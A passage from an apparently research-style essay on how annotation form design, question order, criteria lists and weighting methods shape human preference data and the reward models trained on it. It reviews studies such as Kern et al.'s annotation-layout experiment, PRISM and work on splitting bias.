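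Xing also calculates the minimum number of answers a learner needs to tell whether one response leads another by a given amount or trails it by the same amount. For a lead of 0.12, with full attention and no default, the learner needs at least 225 answers to be wrong no more than 5% of the time. If attention falls to a tenth, the minimum rises to 22,500, because it grows with the inverse square of attention. More answers can therefore make up for low attention. But with an unknown default of −0.48, no number of answers is enough.

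### Votes from Chatbot Arena

To see whether real choices break the loop condition, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing was left with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The analysis splits the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by the squared size of the whole, with more weight on pairs with more votes. This share is 31% for D, E and F, and it was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

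Random error produces some cycles even when scores fully explain people's preferences. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed 4.2% or more in about 0.8% of runs (p = 0.008). The votes therefore contain more cycles than chance would produce if each model had a single true score.

The misfit is small. A single vote can carry at most one bit of information, and the best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 bits after a correction for random error. Majorities go in a circle only when the cyclic part is large enough to dominate the rest, as Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. Xing found no individual loop of three models that stood out after accounting for the number of loops.

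The result also depends on the treatment of ties, which made up 31% of the original comparisons. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when the analysis also included pairs with few votes, the excess was not significant at all. Xing suggests that ties are uninformative answers that diluted the evidence.

Xing calls the excess consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it. The votes combine many prompts and many people, and Xing acknowledges that this alone can produce a cyclic part. For example, if one model is better at code and another at poetry, their results against a third may depend on what people asked.

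The test also cannot detect the effect of a question on the form that raises the weight on warmth equally in every comparison, because such a question adds nothing to the cyclic share. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is therefore no evidence against this kind of shift in people's weights.

### Response times and gaze

If the choices don't contain enough information, developers could record something else. Xing looked at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time, and they recorded how long people took and where they looked.

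The true difference affected some people's choices much more than others'. For each step of difference, the log odds of choosing correctly rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. In Xing's model this is a sixfold range in attention, though eyesight and effort also affect these figures.

Response times contained more information than choices about the size of a difference. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. With response times, a developer might be able to tell a small difference from a large one that annotators had trouble seeing, which the choices alone don't allow.

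Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of true difference. In the model, gaze acts like a default. But people may look longer at the option they have already begun to favour, so the gaze could be a result of the choice. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging replies, and Xing presents the experiment as a demonstration of the model's parts rather than as evidence about annotation.

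Neither measurement would clearly reveal a shift in the weight on warmth. An annotator who now gives warmth double weight does find B better at that moment, and the time taken would presumably reflect the gap as the annotator now sees it. Eye tracking might show that the annotator spent longer on the friendly passages of a reply, but someone who had always cared about warmth would do the same. To tell these two annotators apart, a developer needs to know what the first would have chosen without the question. The most direct evidence comes from similar annotators who were randomly assigned not to see the question before choosing.

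## Question order in the forms that annotators fill in

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to forms that laid out the same two questions about tweets in different ways. They then trained a separate model on the answers from each form.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. They read definitions and examples, then marked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. A tweet could contain both. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and every tweet received labels from three annotators in each of five layouts.

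One layout put both options on a single screen. The other four used separate screens. In two of these, annotators answered both questions about a tweet before moving to the next. In the other two, they answered one question about all their tweets, then went back to the start to answer the other.

| Layout | Offensive language (% of tweets) | Hate speech (% of tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
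| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| In rounds, hate speech first | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| In rounds, offensive language first | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Annotators gave the fewest labels of both kinds on the single screen, with 78 per 100 tweets in total, compared with 87 to 91 in the other layouts. They may have been avoiding effort, since an annotator who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. Kern and colleagues also suggest distinction bias, in which people who see two categories side by side exaggerate the difference between them and pick one. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they say they should have included a version with the boxes in reverse order. Neither explanation involves an earlier question changing a later answer.

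Annotators who worked in rounds answered one question about every tweet, then went through the same tweets again to answer the second. They found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they looked for it in the first round and in 54.4% when they did so in the second. Kern and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue explain the difference, but they did not test for either.

The conversational rule against repeating oneself could also make annotators less likely to apply the second label. The tutorial defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements of hate speech, so an annotator who had already called a tweet hateful might not have also called it offensive. But this effect should be strongest when the questions come back to back, as in the tweet-by-tweet layouts, and there the share of offensive language was 58.8% after the hate speech question and 58.5%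 before it. Fatigue is therefore a better explanation for the drop in the second round.

Annotators who spent their whole first round looking for hate speech found it in 33.5% of tweets, compared with 29.6% for those who judged each tweet for hate speech and then for offensive language before moving to the next. Kern and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it fits a focusing account better than the others in their study. Fatigue can't easily explain it, because annotators who looked for hate speech in the second round also found more of it (31.8%) than those in either tweet-by-tweet layout. Looking for one thing for a long time may have led annotators to see more of it. But an annotator who knows that the next screen offers a milder label also has less reason to use the harsher one for a doubtful tweet, which would produce the same difference without any change in what annotators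 cared about.

The tweet-by-tweet layouts provide the cleanest test of question order, because the two questions are only seconds apart and annotators are about equally tired for both. Annotators found hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second, a slight contrast effect. Kern and colleagues report this gap as highly significant (t = 5.93), which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Even if all of the roughly 18,000 answers were independent, a gap of 1.4 points would be only about two standard errors, and answers from the same annotator are not independent. Comparing the same tweets in both layouts makes the test more sensitive, but probably not by enough to explain the reported t value, though the small effect may still be real.

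Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that found a larger gap. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. They marked 33.8% as offensive language when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second, which doesn't support Kern and colleagues' statement that the converse was true when the order was switched. In both experiments, annotators marked fewer tweets as hate speech after a question about offensive language, but asking about hate speech first made little difference to the offensive language labels.

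Repetition may explain why the effect in the larger study was so small. The students in the dating experiments answered the dating question once, without warning, but an annotator on the thirtieth tweet has already answered both questions 29 times and probably has both in mind before reading it. This could weaken the effect of question order. However, answering repeated questions about hate speech may still keep annotators' attention on it throughout the session, whatever the order. To detect that, researchers would need a group whose form never mentioned hate speech.

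These percentages also don't measure decision weights. The share of tweets with a label is an average, and in the dating experiments the averages hardly moved while the correlations rose sharply. To test weight, researchers could use the annotations that Kern and colleagues have published to measure, for example, how much the presence of a slur raises the chance of a hate speech label in each layout. The annotators also gave no overall verdict, so the experiment resembles the survey about Clinton and Gore more than the one about dating and life.

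### What the models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each layout. BERT is a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained each model on 2,250 tweets, with three labels per tweet, and tested it on the other 750. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

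They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a label and on tweets without it. Tested on labels from all five layouts together, the models scored between 0.772 and 0.802 for offensive language and between 0.681 and 0.704 for hate speech. The lowest score for offensive language came from the single-screen layout. The highest score for hate speech came from the tweet-by-tweet layout that asked about hate speech first, and the lowest came from the other tweet-by-tweet layout.

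Kern and colleagues found that models did not do best on labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have if each layout had given annotators its own idea of hate speech and the models had learned that idea. Perhaps the layouts mostly changed how readily annotators applied a label, or how carefully they worked, rather than which features of a tweet they responded to. The differences may also have been too small to detect with three labels per tweet.

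The models' predictions provide some evidence that training passes on a systematic difference between layouts. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They measured it between the majority labels from each pair of layouts, and then between the predictions of each pair of models.

| Layouts compared | Agreement between annotators' majority labels | Agreement between models' predictions |
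|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, single screen with each other layout | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Offensive language, the other four with one another | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Hate speech, all five with one another | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, as we would expect if much of the annotators' disagreement was random and training averaged it out. But the model trained on labels from the single-screen layout still differed noticeably from the others on offensive language. Annotators using that layout had applied the offensive-language label least often, and training apparently did not average out this difference. For hate speech, the labels that agreed least with the rest came from the layout that worked in rounds and began with offensive language, but the model trained on them was no more unusual than the others.

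Two groups of three annotators would disagree on some tweets even if they used the same layout. The comparison has no baseline for that disagreement, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the layouts. Kern and colleagues also studied a classifier that finds offensive tweets, rather than a reward model, and did not use it to train another system. Their experiment therefore tests only the first part of the fourth premise, the step from annotators' answers to a learned score.

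### Overall judgment before or after the criteria

The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference put the criteria before the overall judgment, as the narrower version of the second premise requires. The original HelpSteer is harder to classify. Its published list of five qualities begins with helpfulness, the closest to an overall rating, but annotators may not have rated them in that order. If all five scales were on one screen, annotators could have started anywhere and gone back to change an answer.

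Two evaluation studies from 2026 put the overall choice and the specific criteria in opposite orders. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) asked for the overall choice first. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons between seven text-to-speech systems. After hearing two recordings of a sentence, each listener chose the better one or marked both as good or both as bad. The platform locked this answer before showing six criteria, including intelligibility, expressiveness and background noise. Anand and colleagues used this order to avoid overloading listeners and to keep them from rationalising their choices.

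Listeners chose between two recordings before rating them on the criteria, and locking the choice stopped them from revising it afterwards. But they had already been prompted to think about the criteria. Recruits had to use them to justify their choices in a trial, and each listener then judged 150 sentences, with the same criteria each time.

The lock also doesn't stop the choice from influencing the ratings. Someone who has just committed to one recording has a reason to rate it higher on everything. Anand and colleagues describe the ratings as an independent breakdown, and they trained a classifier to predict the overall choice from them. It was right 86.1% of the time on languages it had not seen in training, which they take as a sign that listeners rely on stable criteria. We would also expect high accuracy if listeners had adjusted their ratings to match their choice. Anand and colleagues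 also found that expressiveness and intelligibility predict the choice best. Those qualities may have the most weight in the choice, or listeners may cite them most readily to justify it.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) checked the judgments of language models by asking six graduate students to compare answers to programming tasks from the point of view of a particular user, such as a novice. The students picked a winner or a tie on seven dimensions, including clarity, tone and cognitive load, before they picked an overall winner. Each student judged 12 pairs in about an hour. Several said that the work was difficult or exhausting, and that they sometimes skimmed long responses and relied on rules of thumb.

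A tired annotator who has just chosen a winner on each of seven dimensions can easily choose the overall winner by counting those choices. That would give every dimension on the form roughly equal weight and anything the form leaves out no weight. On the original programming tasks, pairs of students agreed on the overall winner 94% of the time but on individual dimensions only 55% of the time. Counting could produce this pattern, because disagreements on separate dimensions partly cancel out. A clear overall impression that the students found hard to divide into seven parts could also produce it.

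Itzhak and colleagues also told the students not to judge correctness, because the study was about how well a response suited the user. In the team's survey of 51 people, mostly technical users, 92% said they judge by correctness, more than named any other criterion. The overall preference on this form therefore excludes the most common criterion. The researchers intended this, but a developer who forgot to list a criterion could get a milder version of the same result.

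Neither team varied the order of the questions. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to rate the criteria before or after the overall judgment and then trained a reward model on each set of answers. We therefore can't determine from the existing forms whether query theory or the conversational rule better predicts how annotators use criteria that come first. HelpSteer3-Preference shows that a large public dataset can meet the condition in the second premise, but it doesn't show how common such forms are among the companies that keep theirs private.

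### Changing the question on purpose

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole path from question to learned reward. Every algorithm that learns from human preferences assumes some rule by which people turn their values into choices. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm infers the wrong values. Researchers usually respond by improving the assumed rule, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to follow the rule that the algorithm already assumed.

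Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination. They lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared short sections of two routes. They could compare the sections by the points collected within each one, which the researchers call partial return, or by regret, meaning how far each one departs from the best possible play.

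These rules can rank two sections differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sections last three moves. In the first, the vehicle picks up two coins but heads directly away from the destination, while in the second it picks up nothing but heads straight for the destination. The first scores −1 and the second −3, so the first has the higher partial return. But the first leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than the second does. Counting those moves, the second is better by 4 points and so has the lower regret.

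In the experiment on wording, three groups of nine people compared the same pairs of sections. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers chose to encourage partial return, and the third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they chose to encourage regret. The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant.

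Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then had an algorithm learn a reward function from each group's choices, and checked how often that function led to near-optimal play. Both altered questions did so more often than the control question when the algorithm assumed the matching rule. Everyone had learned the same point values, so the values can't explain the difference. This experiment comes closer to testing the fourth premise than the one with tweets, because it includes both a learned reward and the resulting behaviour.

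The evidence is still thin. With nine people in each group, a few unusual participants could affect the result, and the significance test compares individual choices, even though choices by the same person are related. The researchers judged the improvement in play from curves, without a formal test. The changed wording also replaced the overall question with a different one, and someone asked about immediate outcomes is right to ignore later ones. Asking about warmth before an unchanged question about which response is better is a subtler influence.

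A follow-up showed that the effect of wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that carried the vehicle to a random place, and gave each of three questions to ten people. They chose one question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider both where the vehicle would end up and the points along the way. It significantly moved choices towards regret, but not towards the intended rule. Developers who reword a question to correct one distortion might therefore introduce another.

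Another of their experiments more closely resembles a focusing experiment. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", but 39 people saw each section's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither figure. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the figures. In both groups that saw a figure, people's choices fitted the corresponding rule better than the control group's did (p < 0.01), and the learned reward functions generally led to better play. Showing a figure draws attention to it, but also saves people a calculation they might have got wrong or skipped. As with the reminder about kidney disease, the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of information.

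Training can have a similar effect even after the form stops mentioning the consideration. In groups of ten, people who had learned to judge by partial return in the delivery game later relied on it more in a different game about a spaceship. Training in regret did not carry over, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate. If the criteria in annotation guidelines work the same way, they could shape an overall choice even when the form asks for that choice first, as the speech study's form did.

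### The order of the responses

The order of the two responses is a separate issue from the order of the questions. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, for example on the left. Developers can deal with it by placing the responses at random or by asking about each pair twice, with the positions swapped. Itzhak and colleagues randomised positions for half of the students' assignments and showed each pair to their language-model judges in both orders.

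Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for an effect of the questions. Suppose an annotator's log odds of choosing Response A are 0.8, and whichever response comes first gains 1.0 in log odds. The annotator then chooses A 86% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. With random placement, the average is 65%, so A still wins, though by less than it would without position bias, when its share would be 69%. In the earlier example, a question about warmth cut A's share to 40%. If that question appears on every form, A's share is 40% in both positions, so B still wins after averaging.

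An even split can also hide a strong position bias. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts they also gave a deadline of between one and five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended on the position of the options. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the options changed places. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a similar test to 29 other models, and only leading commercial ones chose an option that could meet the deadline at least 95% of the time.

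Annotators' ratings can also depend on the items they have just judged. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people rate how subjective texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have begun looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This would be a contrast effect between texts rather than between questions, and the evidence for it is one person's recollection. The texts appeared in random order, which should turn most such effects into noise, but a fixed order of questions would not do the same for effects between questions.

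### Language models as annotators

Language models now supply many of the judgments that people once did. Question order could affect these judgments too, though for a different reason, since models have no human memory in which one thought could crowd out another. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If a prompt asks for an accuracy rating and then a verdict, the model's rating becomes part of the text from which it produces the verdict.

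Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, compare language models' sensitivity to prompt layout with order effects in surveys. In their demonstrations, seemingly minor choices, such as how a prompt was phrased or which model was used, changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points. That range covers several kinds of change and doesn't isolate question order. They also warn that a model can be 95% accurate and still distort a later analysis if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. The same applies to a reward model whose errors consistently favour, say, warmer responses.

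Developers can ask a language model for its verdict in a fresh session that contains none of the earlier questions, but they can't make a person forget having answered them. A fresh session removes the influence of the model's earlier ratings, but not the influence of anything mentioned in the prompt. In Constitutional AI, developers put a principle in the prompt because they want the model to give it weight.

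Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that superficial qualities sway language models more when they compare two responses directly than when they judge each one separately, as Tripathi and colleagues also found later. They also tested whether writing an analysis before the verdict would help, using 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a test in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the response that followed the instruction.

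| Model | Scored separately (%) | Compared directly (%) | Compared after explaining both together (%) | Compared after analysing each alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 63 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 77 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 83 | 86 |

Explaining the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before the verdict helped none of these models and slightly harmed most of them. Analysing each response in isolation before comparing them did help, although GPT-4o hardly changed. Writing an analysis first can therefore change a model's verdict, but the effect depends on whether the model is shown both responses while writing it.

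Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the model correctly described the faults of the worse response but chose it anyway, so mentioning a fault just before the verdict was not enough to make the fault decisive. Because the sample included only wrong verdicts, we can't use it to estimate how often writing down a fault led a model to the right verdict.

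Separate scoring is not always better. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary responses with human judgments, the same four models matched the human choice 61% to 69% of the time when they compared responses directly, but only 52% to 62% when they scored them separately. Direct comparison reveals small differences between two good responses, but in the adversarial pairs it also means that superficial differences can determine the result. These models are old, and the gap on the adversarial pairs was smallest for GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, so newer models may be less vulnerable.

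Language models can also suggest labels for people to check. Kern and colleagues expect this to become more common and warn that annotators may rely too heavily on the suggestions. A suggested label would then act as an anchor, whether or not it changed the weight the person gave to any consideration.

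## Surveys of what people want from AI, and lists of criteria

In a survey of stated preferences, people say how important considerations such as honesty or safety are to them. Survey designers choose which considerations to include and how finely to divide them, and either choice could change the weights that developers take from the answers.

### Priorities and ratings from the same people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from around the world what they wanted from AI, then had them rate real AI responses. The survey contained eight statements, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Participants answered with a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers recorded as a number from 0 to 100. They hid the number from participants so that one answer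 would not anchor the next.

Each participant then held about six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the first message of a conversation, and the participant rated every answer from "terrible" to "perfect". After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on seven of the survey's attributes: factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints, and fit with their own values. They also rated how important each attribute had been in their choice.

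In each PRISM conversation, participants gave overall ratings before answering questions about attributes. But they had already rated the same attributes in the survey, and from the second conversation onwards they had also just answered questions about them. PRISM therefore has no group whose ratings show what people reward before being asked about these attributes.

The survey answers alone show little about what people would give up. Average importance was between 86 and 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, but someone who strongly agrees that all three are important hasn't said which matters more when they conflict. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues also found that these stated preferences correlated only weakly with the attribute ratings people gave after their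 conversations.

### What people said and what they rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this gap using 29,347 PRISM responses rated by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response by computer. Seven were rough text proxies for the attributes in the survey, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The survey had not mentioned the other five, which included length, formatting and refusal language.

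They then estimated how ratings varied with each feature among responses to the same message, controlling for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives the difference in rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Relation to the survey | Difference in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not mentioned | 5.56 |
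| Relevance to the message | Proxy for helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | Not mentioned | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Not mentioned | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Proxy for fluency | 1.58 |
| Words of caution | Proxy for safety | 0.05 |

Length had the strongest association, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to respond in 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing people's preferences. The five unmentioned features together explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies.

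If asking about some attributes had made people ignore everything else, length should not have predicted their ratings so well. This is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, but it is not decisive, because length might have mattered even more to people who had never seen the list. The proxies were also poor measures of what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual participants found a response, whereas they did find longer responses more factual. People who rated a long response highly may have been rewarding what looked like better information.

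Whether people appeared to act on their stated priorities also depended on the choice of measure. Some people rate everything as important, so Chen and colleagues first adjusted each answer by comparing it with the same person's other answers. They then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave it more weight when rating responses. With the text proxies, weight rose by an average of 0.09 points for each standard deviation of priority, which is indistinguishable from zero.

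The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured attributes through other people's perceptions. They scored each model's factuality, for example, by how factual other participants had found its responses. With these scores, the average increase was 0.93 points (standard error 0.23). People who put factuality first favoured models that others found factual, though not responses with more numbers and names. As a check, the researchers matched each priority with the score for a different attribute, and the average fell to −0.06, so the result wasn't just a general liking for good models.

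A third measure, which combined all twelve text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave an intermediate and less certain result. The perception scores may have done better partly because they average over many people, which makes them more reliable than any feature of a single response. People's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next, which weakens all these comparisons. Still, the result suggests that stated priorities contain real information about qualities as people perceive them. A developer who replaces "factual" with something easy to count may train a system towards something respondents didn't ask for.

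Participants' more concrete statements were a better guide to how they weighed concrete features such as length. After each conversation, they wrote comments on what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% for longer ones. The weight a participant gave length was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often they asked for shorter responses in their other conversations. This association also held when the analysis used only comments from earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the weight on length.

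The rules that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have identified, so the percentages are too low. A model with no personal information ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly, and adding people's comments raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. Comments about length helped explain how people differed as a group, but hardly helped predict what a particular person would choose next.

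The comments show that a list can miss something. The survey also had a box marked "Other", which 332 of the 1,500 participants used. The list may also have been incomplete for participants who left the box blank, since people underestimate the causes that a list leaves under "other" when they try to explain why a car won't start.

### Position on the list

PRISM also provides a large test of question order, because each participant saw the eight statements in a random order. If the first consideration has an advantage, as query theory predicts, people should have rated a statement as more important when it came first.

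The importance of statements hardly changed with their position. Chen and colleagues compared the importance of statements in each later position with their importance in first position. The largest difference was 1.4 points out of 100, for statements in seventh place, and the differences were not significant when tested together. The test was strong enough to detect a substantial effect, since the 95% interval for that largest difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 points, while the standard deviations of people's answers on the seven attributes ranged from 14 to 26 points.

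This result is evidence against the thesis that asking about a consideration shifts the weights that end up in AI objectives. It comes from a survey about AI, with random assignment and a much larger sample than most of the experiments that found strong order effects. If honesty ranked first in a survey like this one, its position on the list probably wouldn't be the reason. The effect may be small because each statement names its attribute, whereas people rating life in general have to search their memories for what to consider.

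But the test concerns the order of items within a list, and not the effect of being on the list at all. Suppose the importance that people report for attribute k in position j is

reported importance = a_k + c + p_j

where a_k is how important the attribute would seem to them if nobody had listed it, c is the amount that being on the list adds, and p_j is the effect of position. Random order allows researchers to compare one p_j with another. It can't reveal c, which is part of every answer and cancels out of every comparison. The results would look the same whether c was 0 or 20.

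To estimate how listing an attribute such as safety changes its weight, researchers would have to leave it out of the survey for a random half of participants, then compare how much weight the two halves gave it when they rated responses. PRISM didn't do this. The effect could be small, since merely reading a list of areas of life made no difference to Angelini and colleagues' participants. But rating the areas did, and PRISM participants had to rate every item.

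An average over positions could also hide the effect of one item on another. If safety seemed more important straight after a question about factuality and less important after one about creativity, the two shifts could cancel out. Chen and colleagues report only the effect of position, so their result doesn't rule this out.

### Dividing one criterion into several

How finely a list divides its subject can have a much larger effect. The evidence comes from decision analysis, in which an analyst helps people choose between options, such as plans for managing a lake. The analyst lists the criteria, asks people to give them weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to score each plan.

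Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the items on lists that divided the same three objectives into three, four, five or six items. An objective received significantly more total weight when the list described it in more detail. This splitting effect appeared with several methods of eliciting weights, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. If the same holds for AI, people who compare whole responses should be less susceptible to the effect than people who weight a list of criteria.

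Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone cares equally about safety and honesty. A developer asks them to weight four criteria for answers to a question about fasting for a week:

- The answer warns about the risks.
- It suggests seeing a doctor first.
- It names symptoms that mean one should stop.
- It is honest about how weak the evidence for any benefit is.

The first three items are about safety and the fourth is about honesty. To express the view that safety and honesty matter equally, the person would need to give honesty a weight of 0.5 and split the other 0.5 among the safety items, about 0.17 each. If they give all four items the same weight, safety gets 0.75 in total and honesty gets 0.25.

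Most people probably do something in between. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust them towards what they really think, but not far enough. Someone who adjusts halfway gives honesty 0.375, midway between 0.25 and 0.5, and leaves 0.625 for safety.

Suppose answer A is honest about the evidence and warns about the risks but misses the other two safety criteria. Answer B meets all three safety criteria but claims that the benefits are proven. Each answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

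| How the person sets the weights | Safety, total weight | Honesty, weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to their actual view | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Halfway from equal weights | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The person thinks A is the better answer, but a system trained on either of the other two sets of weights would learn to rank B higher. The developer could have reversed the result by writing three items about honesty and one about safety.

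Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt attribute the splitting effect to salience: people think of a criterion more easily when a list spells it out. If so, the effect is closely related to the focusing illusion. Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation doesn't require a change in attention. Another possibility is that people forget how little each item covers. "Suggests seeing a doctor" is only one part of safety, so it should get less weight than safety as a whole, but people may not reduce its weight enough. The splitting effect is therefore good evidence that the way a list divides a subject changes the weights, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause.

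Telling people about the problem doesn't reliably solve it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training would help in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the university students in the study avoided the effect. Nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a criterion grew in proportion to the number of items under it. The students may not be a good guide to how people normally answer, because some of them treated the task as an exercise in calculating their way around the bias, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*

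### Evidence from real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues report in their review that all five experimental studies of splitting found a difference between the weights of divided and undivided criteria. They then looked for similar patterns in 61 real decisions about the environment and energy. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights from lists with unequal groups, items in the smallest group had a higher average weight than items in the largest group, which seems to point the other way.

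The difference comes from the procedure, because in most of these cases people first divided the weight between broad groups and then divided each group's share among its items. With the fasting list, they would first weigh safety against honesty. If they gave each group half, the three safety items would get 0.17 each and the single honesty item 0.5. Those weights are right for someone who cares equally about the two groups, but they give honesty twice the weight it should have for someone who cares equally about all four items. A developer can't tell from the weights alone which of these people answered, and Marttunen and colleagues make the same point about their own cases.

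They also found little sign that people prefer equal weights. Across 96 sets of weights for broad groups, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the two were close to equal in only 5% of sets. Most people therefore don't divide the weight evenly, though they may still start from equal weights and move some distance away from them, as Jacobi and Hobbs's theory holds.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, raise a more basic objection to some of the experimental evidence. They show that averages over a large group tend towards equal weights whatever weights the individuals give. Suppose four people weight the fasting list, and each puts all the weight on a different item. The average weight of every item is 0.25, so the three safety items get 0.75 in total. Yet nobody gave the items equal weights, and three of the four people may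 simply care most about safety. To show that splitting changes people's judgments, researchers therefore have to compare the weights that the same individuals give to divided and undivided lists.

This is a strong objection for psychology. It is less reassuring for a developer who averages survey answers and puts the average into the objective. If averages tend towards equal weights, a subject's share of the total depends on how many items it has, even if no respondent has made a mistake.

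### Weighting the criteria for AI responses

The rubrics that developers use to score AI responses have the same problem, often without any human weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Criteria Matter* that developers commonly give every criterion equal weight. In one of their examples, a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that names Paris because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a less informative response wins because its single recommendation earns credit under three overlapping criteria.

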